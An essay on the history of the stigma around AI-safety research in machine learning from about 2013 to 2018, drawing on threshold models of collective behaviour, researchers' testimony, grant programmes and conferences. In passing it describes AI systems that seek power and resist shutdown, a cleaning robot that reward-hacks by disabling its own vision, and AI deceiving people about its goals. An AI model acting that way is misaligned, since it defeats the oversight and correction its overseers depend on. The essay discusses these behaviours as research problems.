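Colleagues' judgement of a subject can affect a researcher's career in several ways. A doctoral student usually depends on one supervisor for a topic, for money and for the letter of recommendation that later employers will read. Anonymous reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts, committees of professors make appointments, and panels of other researchers advise on grants. A student who can't publish also won't get a good postdoctoral position. The students Hobbhahn met knew that many academics considered AI safety "not serious" or "too abstract", and they regarded working on it as a risk to their careers.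 Hobbhahn came to think it mattered whether academics found the subject reasonable, even if they would never work on it, because they would review the papers and decide on the funding of those who did.

Such a setback need not be due to stigma. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has worried about extinction since before entering the field, points out that no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone. A reviewer who rejects a paper on AI risk for lacking experiments may be holding it to the same standard as any other paper. The author still loses the publication, and other students may blame the subject.

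Researchers can also keep quiet because they expect a penalty, even if no one has been punished. Their silence then misleads others. Before he entered the field, Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers "must have good reasons" not to worry about it. He later decided the main reasons were cultural and historical. After several rounds of hype and disappointment, the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded.

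This is how pluralistic ignorance can arise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein says in *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019) that every society has some of it, because what people say depends on what social norms permit.

### Ten researchers who wait for one another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how such a silence can last. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first rioter. The two crowds differ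 in only one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

Suppose that ten machine learning researchers all privately think AI risk deserves serious work. The first will say so in public once one other respected researcher has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. None is willing to speak first, so all ten stay silent. Each sees nine colleagues who never mention the subject and concludes that all nine think it is nonsense.

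Then a professor from outside the group, who has a secure job, speaks up. That is enough for the first researcher to speak too. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the second researcher. After ten steps all ten have spoken, without anyone changing their mind about AI.

As with the riot, a small change can prevent this result. If the first researcher also waits for two voices, the professor speaks and nobody follows. The professor's standing can make up for this. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a paper on why revolutions take everyone by surprise, the economist Timur Kuran refined this kind of model by giving more weight to influential people's opinions. If the professor counts as two ordinary researchers, both of those who were waiting for two voices speak. That brings the count to four, so the researchers with thresholds of three and four join in, and again all ten end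 up speaking.

Granovetter expressed the general case as an equation. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at most x, and let r(t) be the share that has acted by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. For the ten researchers, F(0) = 0, so if nobody has spoken, nobody will until something outside the group prompts someone to.

Kuran's model also explains where a threshold comes from. Taking a public position raises or lowers a person's reputation, and hiding a belief causes some loss of integrity. Suppose a professor who speaks about AI risk loses 10 − n points of reputation, where n is the number of respected researchers who have already spoken, and a professor who stays silent suffers d points of discomfort. The professor speaks once the discomfort is at least as large as the loss of reputation, which happens when n reaches the threshold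 of 10 − d. A professor whose discomfort is 6 waits for four others to speak.

A student has more to lose, so suppose the student's penalty for speaking starts at 14 points instead of 10. Even if the student is much more worried than the professor, with a discomfort of 9, the threshold is 14 − 9 = 5, and the student still speaks later than the professor. How early people speak is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

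In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to the East European revolutions of 1989. He argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chance of a successful uprising.

The example fits machine learning in the 2010s only partly. By 2015, Russell, Legg, Schmidhuber and Sutton had all said in public that machines might surpass people or escape their control. Four such statements would have been more than enough to prompt the ten researchers above to speak up, yet most of the field didn't follow. One explanation is that few researchers were hiding any urgent concern, which would fit the 63% who told Grace and her colleagues in 2016 that Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than others. Another is that these four had little influence on the people who mattered. Krueger recalls that the deep learning researchers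 around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced.

Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. Sceptics who interpreted the field's silence as considered disagreement made that mistake, and so did any safety researchers who interpreted it as hidden support.

### Krueger in Montreal

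Krueger has given the fullest first-hand account of holding these views inside a leading laboratory. He arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, and believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would look forward to machines replacing humanity, or would have hardly thought about the risk. A few did look forward to being replaced, but most had hardly thought about the risk.

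At first Krueger kept quiet because he didn't know how people would react. In the first conversation he remembers, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth, and after that, it's hard to predict". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a machine would probably want to colonise the universe and could convert the planet and its inhabitants into something more useful to it. He thinks they still considered him crazy at the end, and they seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

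Some of this was surely a reaction to his wording, since most people would laugh if told that a computer will eat the Earth. The subject itself can't have been forbidden, because one of the others had brought it up.

Early in 2015 Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent the laboratory's mailing list a Radio-Canada interview in which he had played down the danger, and an article, apparently from Popular Science, about FLI's January letter. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the research document attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably to win wider support. He wanted research to be radically refocused on the risks, and thought political change was an even bigger priority, because the immediate rewards of powerful AI would tempt companies and nations. He also quoted a passage from the document that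 the article had left out, about systems that avoid being shut down.

The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. People also argued about it in person for some weeks. Krueger best remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

Krueger describes this as coming "out of the closet". He says that when he began a decade of such arguments, virtually everyone he talked to openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. He wrote this more than ten years later, as a committed advocate, and admits that he doesn't remember the first conversation very well. His 2015 email to the list is better evidence of how things seemed at the time, and it is more hopeful. He wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

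The exchange also suggests that the laboratory was fairly tolerant. Krueger, then a master's student, sent 21 messages disagreeing with Bengio, his supervisor, in front of everyone. He probably wouldn't have done so if he had expected it to ruin him. Bengio replied eleven times, though he could have ignored the subject if he had thought it beneath discussion. Krueger later took his doctorate at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio led.

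By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Bengio had moved from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, though he still saw more pressing problems. At conferences, Krueger would tell strangers that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would reply that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision or some other topic. When he asked whether the danger worried them, they said not really. He felt like a cult member whose listeners change the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

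Krueger found this bizarre, but many of these people may have held the most common opinion in the 2016 survey, that the problem was real but could wait. He also notes that many researchers thought it was fine for others to work on something speculative. That attitude would not have drawn anyone to the subject, but nobody would have lost a job because of it.

### Other testimony

The best-known story of hidden interest in AI safety comes from Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), which summarises a talk there about "breaking the taboo" on the subject. A postdoc had pursued his interest secretly so that his professor would not find out, and later learned that the professor was also researching the subject secretly so that nobody else would find out.

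This is the smallest possible case of pluralistic ignorance, with two people who each have a threshold of one. It is weak evidence, because Alexander heard the story from a speaker, named no one in it, and was describing an event meant to make the subject respectable. Both men still did the research, though fear kept them from collaborating and kept their work from influencing anyone else.

If Russell was right that senior colleagues were privately worried, they fit Kuran's model in that their public positions differed from their private ones. But senior researchers have the safest careers, so they may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as concern for the field's funding or reluctance to appear in news stories illustrated with the Terminator.

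Andrew Davison described himself as "going out on a limb" in scientific circles by claiming that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 to 30 years. In the fuller text that Slate Star Codex reproduces, he followed this remark with "to which I hope I belong(!)". He expected some loss of standing, or at least thought he should joke about it, but he urged scientists and the public to discuss the subject anyway. He said only that he was not among the super-optimists about the effects of superhuman AI.

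An anonymous commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a 2022 forum post, had worked early in their career at the AI lab of one of the largest technology companies. They recalled that mentioning the safety of general AI there was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting because they had other work to do, and rude because it implied that their work might be harmful. They also considered it low-status because they associated it with LessWrong and with people who cared more about science fiction than about discrimination. The group was not working on anything much like general AI, so its members had some reason to find the subject irrelevant.

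The commenter had a proposal for persuading such people but declined to state it, because it would be unpopular and they didn't yet have enough "social capital" on the forum. Evidently, people also needed some standing among safety researchers before they felt free to voice unpopular ideas.

Some researchers were more indifferent than hostile. A safety researcher at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague found that most people there thought normal engineering caution would be enough. He attributed this to a lack of deep reflection and the difficulty of accepting an idea that would interrupt a life's work. But when people learned what he worked on, one of them asked him whether to publish an idea that might be dangerous.

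### Lost papers, jobs and supervisors

These accounts describe odd looks, mockery, awkward lunches and secrecy, but none includes a rejected paper, a lost job or a supervisor's refusal. They are decent evidence that a stigma existed in some laboratories and that some researchers feared it. There is little evidence that it directly ended or seriously damaged anyone's career.

Some kinds of harm would leave little evidence. A hiring committee doesn't tell an applicant that a remark about superintelligence led to their rejection, and the members may not know it themselves. An author whose paper is rejected can't tell whether an anonymous reviewer disliked the subject or the work. People who drop an interest in AI risk in their first year of graduate school have only a decision to report, and no particular reason to write about it.

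But a student knows about a supervisor's refusal, and a researcher knows when a manager cancels their project. Since about 2023, when concern about AI risk became common among eminent researchers, anyone with such a story has had a sympathetic audience and little reason to keep it secret. Krueger has written at length about his grievances against the field in those years and would presumably have mentioned a refusal or a lost post. His account includes no such case, which makes it less likely that they were common at Montreal, though some may have occurred.

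A controlled test would be better evidence than memories, but nobody appears to have run one in the 2010s. Researchers could have sent reviewers the same paper with one of two introductions, one that motivated the work by the risk of extinction and one by reliability, and compared the scores. They could have done the same with job applications.

### What became of early safety researchers

Some people who took up AI safety early have done very well. Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students by January 2023, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, the notes to a podcast interview. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger then spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. Mila lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, where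 his labmates once thought he was crazy, and as the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a nationally funded research position.

Viktoriya Krakovna, who co-founded FLI, became a research scientist at DeepMind and was working there on the safety of general AI in January 2023, according to The Inside View, a podcast. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised GiveWell on research problems in 2015, became a professor at Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied under Russell at Berkeley and became a professor at MIT. Dan Hendrycks earned a doctorate at Berkeley and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Hobbhahn names Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Krueger among the people who had made the academic safety community much bigger by 2022.

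These careers show that early interest in AI safety didn't have to be ruinous. They can't show how often it was harmful, because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by those who came through it. Suppose that 40 doctoral students took up AI risk in 2014, that ten of them would have won good research posts if there had been no stigma, and that the stigma kept five of those ten from getting one. Someone looking for successful early safety researchers ten years later would find five flourishing careers and no damaged ones, because the other five would have left for software jobs and nobody would think of them as safety researchers. Without the stigma, the same search would find ten flourishing careers. Since the search finds only successes in either case, measuring the harm would require counting everyone who started.

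The testimony may exaggerate how hostile the field was, because people write memoirs about being mocked more readily than about colleagues who listened politely and went back to work. The list of careers is biased the other way and understates the harm the hostility did.

Machine learning also grew so fast in these years that almost anyone with a good doctorate in it had excellent prospects. A professorship shows that stigma didn't ruin a career, but a smaller penalty, such as an extra year of applications or an offer from a less prestigious department, would be invisible.

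Most of these five people were also partly protected from the damage. Hadfield-Menell's supervisor was the best-known advocate of the subject in academic AI, and one of the founders of Krakovna's employer had written a thesis on superintelligence. Much of Hendrycks's and Steinhardt's research was about the reliability of learning systems, which machine learning researchers respected whatever they thought of Bostrom. Krueger had the least protection, since he talked openly about extinction in Bengio's laboratory and Bengio disagreed with him. His case is the strongest evidence against the view that taking up the subject ended a career, but he is only one person, and Bengio was willing to argue with him.

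### Extinction and reliability

The reported damage comes mostly from talking about extinction or superintelligence, and hardly at all from studying why AI systems fail. Hobbhahn found it easier not to mention extinction unless somebody asked. Academics were much more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as neural networks giving answers nobody can explain, or systems failing on data unlike their training examples. They tended to ignore blog posts but take papers seriously, even those that had not been peer-reviewed.

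Hendrycks chose his words with academic readers in mind. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out four problems for the field, which are making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deploying them. The abstract bases the case for this work on systems growing quickly, gaining new abilities and entering high-stakes settings. In a later forum post that discussed many of the same problems in terms of extinction, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk.

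In another post in the series, they wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" (making a system's goals match what people want) were generally toxic words in machine learning. "Safety" was becoming more normal because researchers associated it with respectable topics such as reliability, but people often derided discussions of superintelligence as science fiction. When a reader cited the 2016 survey against this, the reply was that the judgement rested mainly on Hendrycks's own experience since about 2016.

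In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger says that people concerned about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy, by including problems such as keeping driverless cars from crashing. The term became respectable enough that some researchers now use it for their own work without meaning extinction. But which term is respectable can change, and a researcher recently told Krueger that they did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

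A researcher who worried about extinction could thus do some of the relevant work without damaging their reputation, by giving a different reason for it. To that extent, the stigma kept people from stating their motive but not from doing the research. But whenever a researcher who was thinking of extinction wrote about driverless cars instead, others had one fewer visible sign of concern to count, which helped keep them below their thresholds. And someone who wanted to study how a system might resist shutdown, or whether an intelligence explosion was likely, could not easily present that as a problem with driverless cars.

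Hobbhahn found that by 2022 many of the academics he met wanted to make their existing topic sound more like AI safety without changing much of what they did. They wouldn't have wanted the "safety" label if they expected it to damage them, so it had evidently lost most of its stigma among them, though talk of extinction still put them off.

### Students and professors

A doctoral student risks more than a tenured professor by taking up an unpopular subject. The student has perhaps five years to publish enough papers to get the next job, and a supervisor who can veto the topic. The professor can lose grants, invitations and applications from good students, but will still have a salary. Company researchers are somewhere in between, since they don't need a journal's approval but can lose their jobs more easily. Hendrycks and his co-author thought it had become somewhat more acceptable to mention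 general AI in industry than in universities.

Hobbhahn's conversations suggest that people with more secure careers were less sympathetic to the subject. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments and were mostly interested, but many had already committed to another topic and saw no way to switch without substantial risk. They often cared most about finding a way to combine safety work with an academic career. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive.

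Hobbhahn offered several explanations for the professors' reactions. Professors owe their status to their current research, so they have a motive to continue it. They may have felt free to dismiss a student. They had also seen many promises about AI fail and expected the next ones to fail too, which is a judgement about evidence rather than a concern about reputation. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he warned readers not to rely on the pattern.

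If the pattern was real and at least as strong in 2014 as in 2022, the people who could most safely have spoken out were also the least likely to be worried, and worried students had good reason to wait for someone else to speak first.

Even students who did not fear for their careers might not have taken up AI safety. Hobbhahn found that people who agreed the problem was very big, and knew they could contribute, still rarely changed what they worked on. He stopped trying to convert them. Instead, he explained why some people worked on safety and suggested projects close to their existing work. Someone who studied reinforcement learning, for example, could try to infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

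## What happened when grants and respected venues appeared, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, AI safety gained a grant programme, a widely read paper from Google researchers, workshops at the main machine learning conferences, and a meeting that several of the best-known sceptics attended. These changes provide a rough test of how much the stigma mattered. If many worried researchers had avoided AI risk to protect their reputations, they should have started working on it as the risk to their reputations fell. If most researchers simply thought that AI risk could wait, they should have ignored the new opportunities or used them to study problems that already interested them. The test is rough because money, respectability and startling results such as AlphaGo's all arrived in the same period, and nobody can separate their effects.

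### The FLI grants

In late January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for a share of Musk's $10 million. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), warned that creating human-level or superhuman AI might be the last event in human history, a warning missing from the open letter of the same month. It ruled out work that only made AI more capable, and gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Research on near-term problems also qualified if solving them was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions, and the suggested topics included privacy, legal liability and the labour market.

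Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016) shows that applicants for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants had less than six weeks to send in a first proposal, yet GiveWell reports more than 300 applications, which asked for nearly $100 million in total. The number of applications is weaker evidence of hidden concern than it looks, because FLI also invited lawyers, economists and philosophers, kept unsuccessful proposals private, and offered money, which attracts people who care little about the subject.

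The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, and about $7 million in planned awards. Musk's donation supplied $6 million of this, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. The projects fall roughly into five groups, based on their published summaries.

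| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI at or beyond human level | 13 | MIRI's models of agents that do not resist correction |
| Making systems more reliable, secure or easier to understand | 9 | Manuela Veloso's robots that explain their actions |
| Systems that learn what people want or follow ethical rules | 7 | Vincent Conitzer's program for making moral judgments |
| Law, weapons, work and markets | 6 | Michael Wellman's study of how trading programs might destabilise markets |
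| Teaching and meetings | 2 | Jacob Steinhardt's summer programme for gifted high school students |

About half the winners were established computer science academics, including Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Veloso, a past president. Only about six, including Dietterich and Percy Liang of Stanford, worked mainly on machine learning. No project came from the laboratories of Hinton, LeCun or Bengio.

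Established computer science professors led only three of the 13 projects on human-level or superhuman AI, the ones that bear most directly on AI risk. One was Russell, already the best-known advocate of the subject in academic AI. Bart Selman, who had called superintelligence a minor worry, proposed to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to estimate whether machines could reach superhuman intelligence and how quickly. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford wanted to draft a code of ethics for AI research and examine whether it could anticipate superintelligence. Six of the other ten grants went to people who already worked on AI risk or at organisations close to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The largest award, $1.5 million for a policy centre under Bostrom, took more than a fifth of the money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford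 and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the award would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute of its kind.

The remaining four projects, by researchers in AI, software verification and neuroscience, are the most likely cases of the money drawing outsiders into AI risk. A few other winners may have had AI risk in mind without saying so. For example, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans both worked on AI risk, but their summaries do not mention superhuman machines. Applicants had a reason to mention AI risk, since the call gave priority to research on advanced AI, but they also had a reason to leave it out, since colleagues could read the winners' summaries.

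Dietterich accepted a grant but still played down the danger. His project was about learning systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar, behave cautiously and ask people for help. Etopia News (2015) quotes him welcoming the grants but calling it a misconception that growing capability would be the main cause of losing control of AI. He said that ordinary software bugs could cause that too, and that people could usually stop a faulty program by pressing control-C. He granted that capability would be the cause in some scenarios, and that some of the funded research would explore them.

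### Who stayed away, and what the money bought

Leading researchers may have stayed away because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying, rather than because of stigma. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, yet asked them for long applications. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because the grants were small for the effort required, which might also help explain why so few projects dealt with deep learning, but it never found out those applicants' reasons. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it was surprised at how little the winning projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of about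 $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. That would not have been enough for a professor to turn a whole laboratory towards AI risk.

The same review also expressed more concern than before about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no count and named no projects, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. The published summaries show plenty of continuity with earlier work. For example, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend KeYmaera, a program he had already used to check the safety of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The rules allowed this, since the call asked applicants to explain how the project fitted into their present research, and a better tool for proving that software is safe may be useful whatever its origin. But it means that an AI safety grant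 did not always bring researchers into the field.

Open Philanthropy identified nine promising projects that it thought probably would not have happened without the competition, and another four that seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Eight other grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, which included many safety researchers. Open Philanthropy judged that these eight recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway. It had little confidence in these estimates because it had not examined the projects in depth. If they are roughly right, perhaps a quarter to a third of the grants led to work that would not otherwise have happened.

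The one-year grants ended in August 2016 and the longer ones in August 2018. The most useful evidence would be whether the winners kept doing the research afterwards, because those who had only been waiting for permission should have continued, unlike those who had come for the money. Nobody appears to have traced all 37 winners. By April 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, slightly more than one per grant.

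The competition also had effects beyond its grants. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. With access to ordinary government funding, safety researchers would not have to justify taking Elon Musk's money to their universities.

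### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that Musk had helped to found the previous December, described AI safety in terms that any machine learning researcher would recognise. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

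- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish its work.
- Avoiding reward hacking. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. The robot has to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones without asking somebody about every object.
- Safe exploration. The robot should try out ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
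- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The problem of side effects is Russell's point about the things an objective leaves out, illustrated with a vase instead of humanity. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point for every second it takes. The direct route takes five seconds but breaks a vase, and the route around the vase takes six. The robot breaks the vase because doing so scores 5 points, while sparing it scores 4. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list everything else that might break.

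A more general remedy is to subtract points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would resist all changes, including those made by people. If somebody opened a window, the robot would have a reason to shut it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The robot would then lose no points for the window, which would have been open anyway, but would still lose points for the vase. However, standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. Amodei and colleagues don't resolve this problem, but they suggest further approaches.

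This made the subject much easier to work on. A doctoral student could build a simulated room, try a penalty, see how it failed and publish the result within a year. Reviewers could judge the experiment by the standards they used for any other paper, and neither they nor the student needed an opinion about superintelligence. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, so some researchers found that work they had been doing for years counted as AI safety.

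*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Chris Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a "middle way" between those who feared superintelligent software and those who thought such talk was harming the field.

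Dario Amodei gave a scientific reason for the choice in an interview for FLI (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). He said he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but that a researcher who wanted to study how learning systems go wrong should for now stick to the kinds of system people were building. The wording also kept the authors at a safe distance from Bostrom, whether or not they intended that.

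They were already engaged with AI risk before the climate changed. Amodei and Steinhardt had been advising GiveWell on it, and Steinhardt and Christiano both held FLI grants. The episode therefore suggests that some machine learning researchers had been interested all along and needed an acceptable way to present the work, as one would expect if stigma had been holding them back. But it concerns only a handful of people, and their version left some things out. Bostrom and Russell had treated how to stop a machine from resisting shutdown as a central question, but here it appears only in a short aside, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

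### Workshops at the conferences

Also in June 2016, Steinhardt ran a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the machine learning conference ICML. FLI's programme helped pay for it, and Open Philanthropy thought it had been good for the field. That December, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, researchers at NeurIPS workshops presented two safety papers that Evans had co-written. One was about keeping a person involved while a system learns by trial and error. The other, which Krueger also co-wrote, was about systems that must take a penalty to observe their reward.

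A workshop is a day or so of talks attached to a conference, and its organisers choose the papers themselves. Safety researchers could therefore accept one another's work without persuading anonymous reviewers who might think the subject silly, so a workshop paper is weaker evidence of respect than a paper in the main conference. But workshops made safety work less risky for students' reputations. Students could present it at a conference that every employer in the field knew, and meet others who were interested.

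### Carnegie Mellon, June 2016

Less than a week after Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on the safety of AI systems. The audience, 70 to 100 people at any one time, included researchers, officials and a few people from the military. An attendee concerned about AI risk published detailed notes and reported a general belief that long-term problems, such as whether people could control advanced AI, were not a serious issue. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz brought up superintelligence and said that scientists ought to engage with the experts who worried about it. People listened politely when Richard Mallah of FLI explained how a small error in a machine's values could have very bad results, but nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed.

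Most speakers cared a great deal about safety in a narrower sense. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident might frighten the public enough to freeze research. Fear of another AI winter had given researchers a reason to avoid talking about superintelligence, and it now also gave them a reason to support safety work, such as studying the reliability of driverless cars.

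The attendee's notes concentrate on whatever was relevant to long-term control. The attendee talked to only about a dozen people from outside the organisations concerned with it, and did not ask them directly whether they knew the arguments. A second observer, Ariel Conn of FLI, watched all four of the White House workshops held that summer and recalled that researchers were often "very adamant" that talks should cover only short-term issues. When the same people described their own research, they kept bringing up control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced AI too. Both observers wanted the long-term questions on the agenda, so they may have noticed resistance more than indifference.

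The researchers had reasons other than stigma for their laughter and silence. The workshop was about near-term reliability, and officials who could fund or regulate the field were listening. Amodei, who also spoke, took the long-term dangers seriously, but he too thought it was too early to work on them directly and that making existing systems safe was the best preparation.

### Asilomar, January 2017

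Six months later FLI held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the programme and the guests. The grant winners presented their work at a two-day workshop before the main conference, which had sessions on the economy, human-level AI, law and ethics, and one afternoon on superintelligence. LeCun, Bengio, Ng, Etzioni and Kate Crawford all came to the main conference, but none of them was on the superintelligence panels. Ng discussed automation and work, Crawford discussed law, and LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni discussed whether and how people might create human-level AI.

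Scott Alexander thought this arrangement was clever. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, he joked that guests could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area. Prestigious speakers called for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, and the audience applauded. The talk that included the story of the secretive postdoc and professor was among the best received. People then described the generous grants they had won. Alexander thought all this created common knowledge that everyone considered research on the goals of AI valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

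Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Applause is an easy way to produce it. Suppose that in an audience of 100, 30 people are convinced that safety research matters and the other 70 clap out of politeness. Each of the 70 knows their own reason for clapping but not anyone else's. Everyone sees 100 people applaud, and everyone sees that the others have seen it too. Afterwards, a researcher who had been afraid to mention the subject has much less reason to expect disapproval, even though 70 of the 100 never cared about it.

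This is pluralistic ignorance in reverse, because people overestimate the support for a view instead of underestimating it, but it can still remove a stigma. When the ten researchers who wait for one another hear the applause together, the apparent number of supporters exceeds each researcher's threshold, so all ten can speak.

The field's opinion of AI risk probably didn't change much in the six months between the two meetings. Dietterich, Amodei, Mallah and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon spoke at the first and were guests at the second, at Asilomar, which Horvitz helped to organise. But the audiences were different, so the same researcher could reasonably have expected laughter at Carnegie Mellon and applause at Asilomar. FLI had chosen the guests at Asilomar, and many of them held its grants, while the speakers at Carnegie Mellon were addressing a government that might be alarmed.

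The conference also produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements that more than 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to CSER (2017). Alexander called most of the principles under debate generic platitudes. One of the final principles was that efforts to reduce existential risks should be in proportion to the risks' expected impact, so even someone who thought that impact was close to zero could sign it.

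### The limits of the change

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that the open letters of 2015 helped establish AI safety as a "much more mainstream research topic". FLI was assessing its own work, but the description fits research on side effects, robustness and explainable systems. Talk of extinction remained awkward almost everywhere outside meetings like Asilomar, as Krueger found when he raised it with strangers at conferences.

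How much this mattered depends on how far the two kinds of work overlap. Amodei regarded the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. If he was right, a researcher who kept a cleaning robot from breaking vases was helping to prevent AI risk, regardless of their opinion of Bostrom. But in 2016 no cleaning robot could deceive people about its goals or understand that they could switch it off. Researchers who chose only problems they could test on existing systems had little occasion to study dangers that depend on such abilities, and the new respectability gave them no reason to start.

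The mixed result also makes it hard to use the years after 2015 as a test of whether stigma had held researchers back. Studying reliability had never carried much reputational risk, so the growth of that work is weak evidence either way. The risk of working openly on extinction fell much less, and few established machine learning researchers took it up. They may still have feared for their reputations, but they may also have thought other work mattered more, since most respondents to the anonymous 2016 survey rated Russell's problem as less valuable to work on than other problems. FLI could have gathered better evidence at almost no expense by asking its 300 applicants, in confidence, whether they had wanted to do this work before and what had stopped them.

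## What safety researchers chose for themselves

MIRI, the oldest organisation working on AI risk, made little effort to recruit machine learning experts for most of its history, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that such an effort would succeed. The shortage of these experts is therefore hard to attribute to stigma alone, because that explanation assumes that safety researchers wanted the experts, who stayed away to protect their reputations. MIRI's motives are unusually well documented because it argued with its critics at length about recruitment and published the arguments.

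### The turn to mathematics

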